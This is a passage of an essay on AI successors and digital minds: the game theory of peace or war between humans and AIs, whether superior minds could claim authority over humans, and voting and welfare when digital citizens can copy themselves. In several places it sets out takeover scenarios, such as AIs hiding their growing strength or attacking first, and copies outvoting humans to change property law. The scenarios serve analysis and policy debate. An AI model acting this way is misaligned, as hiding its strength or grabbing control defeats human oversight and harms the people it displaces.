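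Humans would be much safer if their work were worth more to successors than the resources humans used. Salib and Goldstein argue that human work could remain worth that much long after AI became better at every task, because of comparative advantage. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. Although the lawyer is faster, she should hire the accountant, because doing the work herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. An AI might similarly pay humans to look after its computers so that it could use its computing power for something more valuable.

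AIs can copy themselves, so they would be short of chips or electricity rather than time. If chips were scarce, humans would be useful employees because they don't need chips to live. If energy were scarce, an AI that could do the same work with less energy would do better to take the energy humans used and, as Salib and Goldstein put it, "let humans starve in the dark". Comparative advantage ensures that workers have something to sell, but not that they will earn enough to buy food. After farmers bought tractors, they could still have found work for their horses, but they stopped keeping most of the horses because the work was no longer worth the feed and land.

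Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would do nothing to restrain an AI so powerful that it could win with almost no losses and had no use for human work. They think only an extraordinarily powerful system would meet this description, partly because people facing defeat could destroy what the attacker wanted. They suggest that humans might build an emergency system to cripple advanced chip production, which matters more to AIs than to people. In the example above, this would raise C. But the emergency system would restrain successors through fear rather than trade, a false alarm could be very expensive, and successors who could rebuild the factories might accept the delay.

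Trade also requires trust, even when both sides would profit from it. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side if both choose it, and the other payoffs are those of the attack game. An AI should then choose peace only if it thinks humans are at least 50% likely to do the same. If peace is worth 14,000, the threshold falls to 10%. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting AIs rights before they are dangerous, partly to build this trust. Paying AIs for work that humans could have taken by force is expensive, so it is a more believable sign of peaceful intentions than a promise.

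### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should usually be a deal that both would prefer to fighting. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, each can expect 40%, so any peaceful division that gives both more than 40% is better for both. The political scientist James Fearon showed in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) that such deals exist under very broad conditions, and asked why rational states would ever fail to make them. One of his answers is that a state may be unable to commit to keeping the deal. He uses this to explain preventive war, in which a declining power attacks a rising one. On his account, if the rising power could commit to not exploiting its future strength, its growth alone would not cause a war.

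Suppose that humans and AIs have 100 units to divide this decade and another 100 next decade. A war in either decade would destroy a fifth of whatever remained to be divided, and the winner would take the rest. Humans would have a 90% chance of winning a war this decade, but only a 10% chance next decade.

If humans attack now, they can expect 0.9 × 160, or 144 units, and AIs can expect 16. If humans keep the peace, they can get at most all 100 units this decade. Next decade, AIs could expect 72 units from a war, so they would accept no less in a settlement. That leaves humans at most 28, for a total of 128 over the two decades. Humans therefore do better by attacking, even though war wastes 40 units. A deal that gave humans 150 units and AIs 50 would be better for both than fighting now. AIs would promise it, but keeping that promise next decade would mean accepting 50 units when they could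 expect 72 from a war.

Even if the AIs in this example fully intended to keep the promise, humans would still have to guess whether the AIs would want to keep it ten years later, when nobody could force them to. An AI that understood this would also have reason to hide its growing strength, or to attack before humans did.

Some prizes, such as control of a world government, seem impossible to share. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems too. Two sides could avoid the losses of a war by drawing lots for the prize, with odds that match their chances of winning that war, but the loser might fight anyway.

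Salib and Goldstein think trade avoids the trap, because it gives both sides something they would lose in a war. In the example, if trade added 8 units to each decade's total, peace could match the 144 units that humans could expect from attacking. If humans had nothing left to sell by the second decade, trade in the first would have to add 16. But trade could also make the problem worse, because AIs could spend their earnings on chips and become stronger sooner.

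Salib and Goldstein recognise this risk. They reply that AIs with roughly human abilities would attack at once if they had no rights, so granting rights could at worst delay a war and make it more destructive. This argument depends heavily on their assumption that the two sides start in a prisoner's dilemma. If humans could have kept control of those AIs without granting them rights, doing so might create a new danger.

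### Instalments, guarantors and stronger agents

People who can't trust each other with a large bargain often split it into smaller ones. A homeowner pays a builder after each stage, so that neither can cheat the other of very much. Humans could do the same with successors, for example by handing over one power station at a time and stopping if the successors broke the terms. This would work well as long as humans could still stop. It would fail at the step that gave successors enough power to refuse, and people might not know which step that was until later.

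An outside guarantor could enforce the bargain instead, as a court enforces a contract or a strong ally protects a small country. No human institution could do this against successors stronger than all humans, so the guarantors would have to be other successors. They would be most reliable if they depended on the same law for their own safety, as Grace's argument requires. Otherwise, a guarantor might gain more by splitting humans' property with the attacker, and humans would need protection from the guarantor too.

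*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) suggests that there is probably a "cosmic host", partly because the universe may be infinite. The host is whatever beings have preferences that dominate at the largest scale. They might be advanced alien civilisations, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. Bostrom thinks these beings may have norms for dealing with one another. A new superintelligence would then have a prudential reason to follow the norms, since it might one day meet a much stronger agent able to punish it. It might also have moral reasons, much as a guest has reason to follow the rules of the house.

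The host might even influence beings it could never reach. Suppose a successor on Earth wants as many statues as possible anywhere in the universe. A distant civilisation could adopt a policy of building some only if it predicts that successors like this one will obey its norms. The successor would then have a reason to obey, even if the two never met. This works only if the civilisation can predict the behaviour of strangers very well and the successor cares about things it will never see.

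If Bostrom is right, successors might have to worry about stronger parties, as the Melians warned the Athenians. But he doesn't argue that cosmic norms would protect the weak. He allows that they might give more weight to powerful civilisations, and that the host might prefer an AI that did not share human goals. A successor could therefore conclude that taking the Earth obeyed the norms. He also says the host might care about the welfare of individuals, which would be better for humans. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the idea rests on poorly grounded assumptions about what advanced AIs and aliens would want.

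Bostrom's essay also makes a more practical suggestion that does not depend on any host. He thinks it could be easier to give a superintelligence goals that limited resources can satisfy than to align it fully with human wishes. Human goals seem somewhat like this, since most people would choose a guaranteed galaxy over a 1% chance of a hundred. A successor with such goals would gain little by taking the last land and energy from humans, so even a small risk of losing what it already had might deter it.

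### Legal personhood for AI today

Current law gives AI systems none of the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose. A company can use software to agree to a contract, but the contract binds the company, and the software cannot sue or own the proceeds. AI systems also have no legal duties of their own, and they are property that their owners may delete.

Some American states have passed laws to prevent AI from gaining legal personhood. Idaho's legislature ruled out personhood for AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment in 2022. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. A 2024 Utah statute forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. These laws were partly a response to campaigns for the rights of rivers, lakes and animals. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by explicitly barring AI systems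 from owning property or serving as company directors.

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the legal status of "electronic persons", mainly so that the robots could be made to pay for damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and by 2020 the Parliament was saying that AI systems have no legal personality.

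Refusing personhood to AI might not keep it out of the legal system. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that, under existing American company law, someone could set up a limited liability company, require it to follow a program's decisions, and then resign, leaving it with no human members. The company would be the legal person, but the program would control its property and contracts. Other lawyers dispute his reading of the statutes.

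The best argument for the bans is that a company could otherwise make its AI legally responsible for an accident, and if the AI owned almost nothing, the victims might get no compensation. Lawmakers could address this by requiring an AI to hold insurance before it could own property or make contracts, and by keeping its developer liable. Legislatures can also repeal the bans if AI systems change. But if Salib and Goldstein are right that granting AIs rights early would show goodwill, a repeal would show less of it once AIs were strong enough to demand one.

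## Whether greater abilities would justify greater authority

Legal personhood would let successors own property and sue people, but it would not entitle them to govern anyone. Power would not entitle them to govern either, just as the Athenians had no right to rule Melos even though they had the power to. Successors might argue that they have a right to govern because they matter more than humans, make better decisions, or have more to gain and lose.

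A surgeon knows far more about an operation than the patient does, but the patient has far more at stake, and the two have equal moral status. The patient has the final say. A small child has just as much at stake in her own operation, but her parents decide for her. Authority does not automatically follow from moral status, competence or stakes, so anyone who bases a claim to rule on one of them has to explain the connection.

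### Whether anyone could rank above a person

The American philosopher Allen Buchanan thinks that making people cleverer through enhancement could not raise their moral status. *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* (Agar, 2012) explains that Buchanan treats personhood as a threshold. Anyone who can reason about what to do, hold others to account and answer to them has the full moral status of a person. Being better at these things does not raise that status, so someone who reasoned ten times as well as anyone alive would be, in Buchanan's words, "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being". Rawls similarly gave nobody extra standing for having the moral powers to a higher degree.

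This fits how people treat one another, since hardly anyone thinks that a brilliant judge's life counts for more than a dull judge's. But a threshold can be strong or weak, a distinction Agar borrows from the philosopher Thomas Douglas. Above a strong threshold, no improvement changes a being's status, while above a weak one, a very large improvement might, though moderate ones don't. Agar compares a weak threshold to the entry test for an intermediate Spanish class, whose students vary a good deal but stay in the same class until they know enough for the advanced one. If all living people fall within one such class, we can't infer anything from their equality about the status of beings far outside it.

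McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, imagines "supra-persons", who surpass us in mental capacity by more than we surpass the highest animals. He argues that few people believe killing an innocent person is wrong whatever the consequences. Suppose killing an innocent person is permissible only if it saves about a thousand other innocent people from being wrongfully killed. McMahan finds it plausible that saving 900 supra-persons might be enough to justify killing an ordinary person, and that killing one supra-person might require saving 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people.

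McMahan suspects Buchanan is right about merely strengthening the capacities we already have. But the capacities that seem to set us above animals, such as self-consciousness, emerged from improvements to simpler ones, and further enhancement might produce another new kind of capacity. For example, a supra-person might directly experience another being's mental states while reflecting on them from its own point of view, which would be more useful to a moral agent than empathy. McMahan admits that such speculations "prove nothing", but he finds it suspiciously convenient to rank ourselves permanently in the top moral class.

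Agar is more confident that higher statuses exist. Rocks, sentient animals and persons have three different statuses, and there is no known limit to how good practical reasoning can become, so he thinks it unlikely that the series stops with us. He doesn't expect us to describe the next status, because if it depends on a form of reasoning, anyone who really understood that reasoning could do it and would already have the status. He concludes that we should defer to sincere beings with better minds, as maths students defer to better mathematicians.

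Three cases are a small sample, and each step up the series adds a new kind of capacity, first feeling and then accountability. The series therefore supports McMahan's suggestion about new capacities better than the idea that extra intelligence is enough. Deference is also riskier here than in mathematics, because superior beings would be judging their own rank, whereas mathematicians have nothing to gain from a proof that 0.999… equals 1, and others can check it. Agar requires superior beings to be sincere, but many slaveholders sincerely believed that they ranked above their slaves.

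### A being that stands to us as we stand to a dog

A successor might think about things no human can follow and find human conversation about as informative as barking. On Buchanan's view, it would still be our equal. Dogs rank below people because they cannot make promises, give reasons for what they did, or complain of unfair treatment. We could do all of these things in our dealings with the successor, even if it found us very slow. On McMahan's view, the successor might rank above us, but only if it had some further capacity that mattered in the way accountability does.

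Buchanan's view has the advantage for now, because nobody has described such a capacity convincingly. But a dog could not describe accountability either, and Agar gives a good explanation of why we would be just as unable to describe such a capacity.

Even if the successor ranked above us, the gap might be small. McMahan's figures imply that one supra-person would count for between 1.1 and two ordinary people, whereas most people would sacrifice a great many dogs to save one human. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025) gives another reason to expect a small gap. It argues that crossing a threshold should bring a moderate change in status rather than a radical one, in reply to critics who object that a tiny difference in some capacity should not make an enormous difference to how much a being matters. But Agar expects a large gap, because the gaps we know of are large.

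None of this would give the successor a right to rule. McMahan's numbers concern who may be sacrificed for whom, not who may give orders. Passengers on a sinking ship might agree that children should have the first places in the lifeboats, but they would not put them in command. People's authority over dogs also rests mostly on competence, since a dog left to itself in a city would soon be hit by a car.

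Agar himself fears that higher beings would use us. People experiment on monkeys to develop treatments for Parkinson's disease, and then give the treatments to human patients first. Higher beings might be just as entitled to experiment on us and keep the benefits. Agar assumes that they would treat us exactly as we deserved, so we could complain only about whoever created them. He concludes that nobody should create them.

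In a 2012 reply, printed beside Douglas's *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status*, Buchanan argues that morally enhanced beings might solve many of our problems and would presumably understand our attachment to governing ourselves. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, rejects Buchanan's objections to higher moral status but defends enhancement on different grounds. He argues that even if ordinary humans became less immune to permissible harm, the overall distribution of that immunity across all beings need not get worse. This may be true, but it would be little comfort to the humans who had lost some of their immunity.

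### Wikler's argument from competence

The American bioethicist Daniel Wikler reaches a more directly political conclusion without assuming that anyone matters more than anyone else. In a chapter of the book *Human Enhancement* (2009), which Hanson quotes at length in his blog post *Future Incompetence*, Wikler observes that people with mild intellectual disabilities may manage well on certain farms but become incompetent when they move to a city. The majority has arranged the city to suit itself, which makes it dangerous for them, and the authorities take away some of their rights to protect them. His argument can be set out in five steps:

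1. Society may restrict the liberty of people below a threshold of competence in order to protect them from serious harm.
2. Where the threshold lies depends on how demanding society is.
3. A majority may arrange society to suit its own abilities, even if this makes life more demanding for others.
4. An enhanced majority could arrange society in ways that today's normal adults could not cope with.
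5. So an enhanced majority would be entitled to restrict the liberty of normal adults for their own good.

Suppose every purchase came with a contract of ten thousand clauses, which enhanced people could read and renegotiate in a second. A normal adult might lose her savings within a week, and a well-meaning government might appoint a guardian to make her purchases. Wikler says the enhanced would be within their rights to do this sort of thing.

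The first step describes what most legal systems do, but no single threshold separates competent people from everyone else. Den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, argues that in practice people judge particular decisions. They weigh the person's abilities against the harm she risks, what she cares about, and how much overruling her would infringe her autonomy. By this standard, the woman in the example might need help with contracts but would keep the right to choose her friends, her religion and her home. Many disability campaigners would reject even more of the first step. The United Nations' disability convention of 2006 requires states to recognise disabled people's legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and to give them the support they need to exercise it.

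The second step is hard to deny. A man who could not read would have managed most of a farm labourer's business in 1700, but would struggle to open a bank account today. However, if a person's incompetence comes partly from how others have arranged society, those others could often remove it by changing the arrangements, so guardianship would be only one option.

That makes the third step the most doubtful. Wikler is correct that nobody has a right to veto every arrangement that disadvantages them, since cities could not exist if people did. But it doesn't follow that a majority may choose any arrangement it likes and then disenfranchise the people who can't keep up. Many countries require public buildings to have ramps, although most people can climb stairs. An enhanced society would probably be rich enough to offer short contracts to anyone who wanted them. The woman could reasonably say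 that neighbours who would rather take away her rights than pay for this are not acting for her own good.

The fourth step is a prediction, and it may hold even if AI systems are not a majority. A few AI systems could make finance or law too complicated for everyone else if they handled most of the business.

Gentzel (2023), in *Protecting civil liberties in a cognitively enhanced future*, argues that classical liberalism lets competent people restrict the liberty of incompetent people for their own good, but doesn't let enhanced people do the same to normal adults. This works if competence means being able to form plans and understand one's own interests, which normal adults could still do in an enhanced society. It works less well if competence means being able to avoid disaster in the society one lives in, as it does for Wikler. Gentzel therefore needs a reason to keep the threshold for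 competence where it is now, and our own interest in staying above it is not a good one.

Wikler himself asks whether guardianship bothers us only because we would be the wards. Hanson calls guardianship by superior minds a test case for paternalists. Anyone who thinks that superior minds may run the lives of others should be willing to let far superior minds run theirs. A commenter on the post answered "No." People who agree with the commenter and reject Wikler's conclusion should also ask whether society now treats people with intellectual disabilities too harshly.

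Even if every step were sound, the argument would justify guardianship, not government. A guardian may manage someone's money but does not gain a right to decide the laws. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, describes how the enhanced might try to extend the argument. Normal adults think they are entitled to set up democracies that exclude children and that some disabled adults cannot understand. Beings capable of much more sophisticated cooperation might likewise think themselves entitled to set up institutions in which we could not take part.

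People do not have to understand an institution to have some control over it. Most voters couldn't explain how a central bank sets interest rates, but they know when prices have doubled and can vote out the government. Humans could keep a similar check on successors as long as they could tell whether their own lives were going badly. This check is also more necessary if the rulers are much cleverer than their subjects. An ordinary guardian answers to a judge of roughly equal ability who can see through his excuses, whereas enhanced guardians would answer only to one another.

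### Minds with more at stake

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, even if its moral status is no higher than a human's. They call a being with higher moral status a super-patient, and treat the possibility of such beings as more controversial.

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" describes many ways in which a digital mind could become a super-beneficiary. It might need much less energy than a human. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of life instead of one. A faster mind could fit thousands of years of experience into a calendar year. Engineers might also be able to give a digital mind pleasures as intense as the worst human agony. Natural selection favored intense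 pain more strongly than intense pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them nearly as much.

Some of the routes depend on a particular theory of well-being. If a life goes well when the being gets what it wants, then a mind engineered to wish only that at least fourteen stars exist would have a good life. It would already have everything it wanted, so it would have no claim to anything more. Someone who wanted to maximise satisfied wishes might want to create many such minds, but the minds would pose little threat to humans in a dispute over land.

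How much others would owe a super-beneficiary depends heavily on the theory of distribution. Suppose 100 units of resources are to be divided between a human, who gets 1 unit of welfare from each, and a super-beneficiary, who gets 99 units of welfare from each.

| Rule of distribution | Human's share | Super-beneficiary's share |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest total welfare | 0 | 100 |
| Equal resources | 50 | 50 |
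| Equal welfare | 99 | 1 |
| Priority to the worse off, with each doubling of anyone's welfare counting the same | 50 | 50 |
| Enough for each to reach 40 units of welfare | At least 40 | At least 0.4 |
| Existing property, if the human owns everything | 100 | 0 |

Only a rule that maximizes total welfare gives everything to the super-beneficiary, while a rule that equalizes welfare gives it almost nothing. A very efficient mind is therefore a problem mainly for utilitarians.

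Large numbers of such minds would be a problem for nearly everyone. If the super-beneficiary made 98 copies of itself, the human would get 1 unit instead of 50 under equal resources or the priority rule, and 50 instead of 99 under equal welfare. With about 150 super-beneficiaries, there would not be enough to bring everyone up to 40 units of welfare. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for conflating one being that outweighs a human with many beings that do so collectively. The example suggests that this distinction matters, because a limit on copying would protect humans under most of these rules but not under utilitarianism.

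Shulman and Bostrom think limits on creating digital minds could be fair. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely restrict how many they made, or require parents to show that they could support their children. Applying the same rule to digital minds would not discriminate against them. Without a limit, a basic income shared equally among humans and digital minds could fall below what a human needs to survive but still be enough for a digital mind.

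Humans might instead claim a right to favour their own community, as states do when they spend more on poor citizens than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a digital mind working as someone's assistant or adviser might belong to that person's community more than a stranger on another continent does. They also warn that people have used similar claims to justify racial oppression.

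Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. A utilitarian would lose almost nothing, and if digital minds made the economy a million times larger, humans would still have a hundred times what they have today. Both sides would do much better than if they gambled on which of them gets everything, but Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that the hard part is making the compromise last once digital minds outnumber humans. They suggest creating digital minds in such a way that a large majority of them want to uphold it.

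That suggestion raises another moral problem, since many people would object to parents who engineered their children to be obedient. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a child has a natural starting point that parents could leave alone, whereas programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences. Programmers might also be able to add respect for humans without causing the inner conflict that an engineered child might suffer.

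A claim to resources is different from a claim to rule. A hospital may owe its sickest patient a great deal of care, but it does not owe him the job of director. Having more at stake could be a reason to give someone more votes, but the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel notes in *Superhuman Moral Standing* that we do not normally give people more moral consideration because they feel joy and suffering more intensely than others.

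### Equal dignity

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that political equality rests on the belief that all people share some essential quality, which he called Factor X, beneath their differences in looks, intelligence and ability. He feared that enhancement would destroy this belief and with it the basis for equal rights. He thought Factor X depended on how reason, language and feeling fit together in a whole human being, and could not be reduced to any one of them. He therefore wanted to protect "the full range of our complex, evolved natures" from attempts at self-modification.

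If Factor X depends on the whole of human nature, it is hard to say which changes would remove it. A gene that prevented short sight presumably wouldn't. Buchanan's threshold also gives equality a basis that would survive enhancement, because enhanced and unenhanced people would all be persons. But Fukuyama was partly worried about what people would believe, and enhanced people might stop believing in equality even if Buchanan is right. Douglas objects that Fukuyama and other critics list reasons against enhancement without weighing them against possible benefits, such as faster progress against pandemics.

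In *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), the legal scholars George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi predicted that posthumans would probably see ordinary humans as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary humans might kill the posthumans first. They therefore proposed an international treaty to outlaw reproductive cloning and any attempt to start a pregnancy with an embryo whose inheritable genes had been deliberately altered. If ordinary humans did strike first, they would resemble the declining power in Fearon's account of preventive war.

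Bostrom replied in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) that posthumans could have dignity without taking any away from humans, whether "dignity" means the moral status that entitles someone to respect or a kind of excellence, as when someone bears a misfortune with dignity. On the danger of violence, he pointed out that societies already contain people of very different abilities, and that laws and institutions usually stop the strong from enslaving the weak. He also expected a continuum of people with different modifications, which would make a war between the enhanced and the unenhanced less likely. *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* similarly notes that capacities already vary continuously across a population and over a person's lifetime.

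This is a good answer to Annas, Andrews and Isasi as long as changes are gradual and varied. It supports Grace's view that a clear dividing line makes an attack on the weaker side easier to organise. But it would offer less protection if one expensive package of changes separated the rich from everyone else, and hardly any from AI systems, which do not form a continuum with humans. It also relies on institutions staying fair. Bognar's *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement* (2025) re-examines the fear of a genetic elite and a vast underclass on the assumption that enhancement begins in a decent liberal democracy. Such a state could pay for enhancements for those who could not afford them. But much of Fukuyama's worry was about whether it would stay decent once an elite had formed.

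### The law on heritable genome editing in 2026

There is no worldwide treaty of the kind that Annas, Andrews and Isasi wanted. The nearest equivalent is the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997, which forbids interventions that aim to change the genes of a person's descendants, but it binds only the countries that have ratified it. Most restrictions are national laws. In 2020, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo. Five of the 75 allowed exceptions, and no country expressly permitted the practice. China had already jailed the scientist He Jiankui, who announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies in 2018.

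Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026) reports that Japan tightened its rules on 17 July 2026 with a law to prevent the birth of children whose looks or other traits had been edited to suit their parents. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports that South Africa's research ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines but withdrew it in 2025, after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected. A national meeting in Pretoria in October 2026 began a wider consultation on whether to allow the practice at all.

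In the United States, Congress has blocked the creation of gene-edited babies since 2015 through a budget provision that stops the drug regulator from considering applications to try it. The ban depends on Congress renewing the provision. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) describes a New York start-up, Origin Genomics, that hopes to show that the benefits of repairing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

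Research continues on embryos that nobody intends to implant. Tangermann (2026) reports that scientists have edited human embryos at the single-cell stage, in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*. The bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson want scientific and ethical standards with credible international oversight before anyone moves from research to pregnancies, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026).

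Even a perfectly enforced worldwide ban on gene-edited children would prevent only one kind of successor. It would not apply to emulations or AI, which could spread much faster than edited children, who take about twenty years to grow up.

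## Voting and representation when citizens can be copied

Democratic constitutions are written on the assumption that people multiply slowly. If a party's members had more children in order to win elections, they would wait about eighteen years for the first extra vote, and the children might support another party. Electoral officials also assume that they can count citizens and that each citizen will still be one person at the next election. Digital minds might copy themselves in minutes, produce copies that share their opinions, and split or merge at will.

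People have manufactured voters before. When the right to vote in Britain depended on owning land, landowners split their estates into parcels just large enough to qualify their dependants. Parliament outlawed this in 1696, but the practice continued into the nineteenth century. Giving every adult a vote made it pointless, because nobody could create adults on demand.

A digital citizen could create many new voters alone by copying itself. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) describes an AI that splits into a million copies on 1 November, each of which applies for unemployment benefit. They all vote on 2 November. The next day they merge into one being, which remembers casting every ballot and keeps a million welfare payments. *Strange Intelligence* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues more generally that a system of individual rights needs stable,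 countable persons.

### From a thousand digital citizens to a majority

Suppose a country with 100 million human voters grants full citizenship to 1,000 digital minds, and each digital citizen copies itself once a month. After ten months there are about a million of them, or 1% of the electorate, which may not seem urgent. They have 40% of the votes after sixteen months, 57% after seventeen and 72% after eighteen. Requiring a two-thirds majority for constitutional amendments would therefore protect humans for only one month longer than requiring a simple majority. A human community that doubled every 25 years would need 425 years to grow from 1,000 to 131 million, as the digital citizens do in seventeen months.

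The example assumes enough computers to run all these minds, and a shortage of chips might slow growth in their number more than any law. A digital majority would also matter less if its members disagreed; in many countries, women are a majority of the electorate but do not vote as a bloc. But copies of one mind would start with the same opinions, and all of them would gain from cheap electricity. Shulman and Bostrom point out that under democratic principles a digital supermajority would control welfare payments and the system of property rights, so it could legally change what humans owned.

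The obvious remedies have drawbacks. In *New in Draft*, an excerpt from his article, Schwitzgebel imagines a rich AI that makes a million duplicates just in time to register for an election. He considers making copies wait to vote, perhaps for seven years, as immigrants typically do before applying for citizenship. Another option is to let each AI copy itself only once a year. The table gives the digital citizens' share of the vote under these and other rules, assuming the number of human voters stays the same and there are always enough computers.

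| Rule | After 17 months | After 17 years |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 57% | Nearly all |
| Copies wait seven years to vote | 0.001% | Nearly all |
| One copy a year | 0.002% | 57% |
| Copies never vote | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Each original shares one vote with all its copies | 0.001% | 0.001% |

A waiting period would stop tricks just before an election, but it would only delay a digital majority, in this example to eight years and five months. Schwitzgebel also considers imposing humanlike costs and delays, so that an AI would need as long as a human couple to produce a new adult. This would probably work, though he notes that AIs might find it needlessly restrictive. Someone would also have to look for secret copies inside private computers. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, accept such monitoring and suggest a digital inspector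 that searches a machine, reports whether a crime is going on, and discards its memories of the search.

Refusing votes to copies would keep the electorate stable but create a class of residents who paid taxes and obeyed laws without any say in them. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, an AI called Shriya duplicates herself, and one works as a scientist while the other looks after their baby. Both would remember voting in the last election, so it would be hard to explain to the one at home why she could not vote in the next.

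Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. After seventeen months, each digital citizen in the example would have 1/131,072 of a vote. That seems fair to a copy made this morning, but not to one who has lived apart from the original for thirty years. Americans would not accept a rule that gave all the descendants of each *Mayflower* passenger a single ballot to share. Schwitzgebel describes a continuum between an exact duplicate and a child whose starting parameters blend those of two parents, so a maker could also easily evade the rule by changing each copy just enough to register it as a new lineage. The law might instead give a copy its own vote once it had become a different person, but officials would then have to measure how different two minds were.

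Counting minds may be the wrong way to allocate votes. A mind that ran a hundred times faster than a human brain would experience 400 years during a four-year parliamentary term. Schwitzgebel asks whether a mind running at a tenth of human speed should have a tenth of a vote. But if votes depended on speed, anyone could buy more votes by buying faster computers.

### Social insurance

Copying would also strain the welfare system. If the country in the example divided $2 trillion a year equally among its citizens, each human would get $20,000 at first, about $8,700 by the seventeenth month and about $1,700 by the twentieth. Working minds would pay taxes, but Shulman and Bostrom expect that unrestricted copying could push wages down towards the cost of running another copy, which would leave little to tax.

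Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a country must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. Regulation would also protect the social safety net. They want it for the minds' sake as well, because companies and governments may lack a parent's affection for what they create.

If someone illegally made many copies, Bostrom and Shulman would allow measures to limit the copies' political power, even though the copies had the same moral status as anyone else. This penalises the copies for their maker's crime. A government could instead punish only the maker, but the copies might vote that government out before it could do so.

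*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, a forum post, calls some of these ideas too conservative and too anthropomorphic, and compares them to updating the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without noticing that its basic concepts no longer fit. This is a good criticism for minds that split and merge freely, because "person" may not be a useful unit for them. It is weaker for emulations that lead separate lives, and any country that holds elections still needs some unit to count.

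### The case for including digital minds

Reserving the vote for humans would avoid most of these difficulties. The main argument against it is that some digital minds might be like us in every way that matters. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that if one being deserves less moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why. They think only psychological and social differences are relevant, so having a silicon brain would not matter in itself. An AI could in principle match humans in those respects, and it would then deserve similar consideration.

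Schwitzgebel and Garza also deny that AIs would owe their makers obedience in return for existing. In one example, an owner stops paying the $10 a month that keeps a humanlike robot alive, buys a magazine subscription instead, and tells the robot to be grateful for the years it has had. They compare this to parents killing their nine-year-old son so that they can afford a boat. They think makers would probably owe such an AI more than they owe a human stranger.

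This is a persuasive argument about how to treat humanlike AIs, but it does not establish that each should have a vote. Children have full moral status and cannot vote. The ability to become a million citizens overnight also matters to how ballots should be counted, though not to whether torture is wrong. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues for legal rights much like those Salib and Goldstein propose, but warns that some rights could make an AI takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. The right to vote is an obvious example.

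Withholding the vote could still be a serious wrong. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI with a mind much like an adult human's. She lives under laws and economic rules she cannot influence, and the company that made her does not let her form political views because they might annoy its customers.

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, argues that people may not know whether a system like Emma is a person or falls far short of being one. In the seventeenth month of the example, wrongly giving the copies the vote would let 131 million unfeeling programs outvote all the humans, while wrongly denying it would disenfranchise most of the country's people. The public may be uncertain too. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts to forecast public opinion ten years after the first digital mind is created.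 The median forecasts were that 60% of citizens would believe digital minds existed, 50% would want to give them basic protection from harm, and 30% would support further civil rights.

### Voters whose makers chose their preferences

Counting digital voters accurately would help little if someone had designed their opinions. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, imagine Robo-Jeeves, a butler with humanlike capacities who endorses whatever political views his owner holds. Giving Jeeves a vote would in effect give his owner a second one, and an owner with a thousand of these butlers would have 1,001. The secret ballot would not solve this problem, because it protects servants who disagree with their employers and Jeeves never does.

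Parents also pass on their politics, but unreliably and to only a few children, who meet plenty of people with other ideas. Schwitzgebel and Garza want something similar for AIs of human moral standing. They think such an AI should appreciate its own worth and, if it can reflect on its values, have enough time and experience to explore other values and perhaps change its mind.

Schwitzgebel and Garza compare two conscious space probes that want to dive into the Sun to collect data. One has wanted this since it first woke. The other had a childhood, went to school and chose a career in solar science. The probes may now be identical except for their memories, but Schwitzgebel and Garza think the one that grew up has chosen more freely. If the same is true of voters, officials could not detect a manufactured vote by questioning the voter, who would defend it sincerely and perhaps well. They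 would have to investigate how the maker had built and trained the voter.

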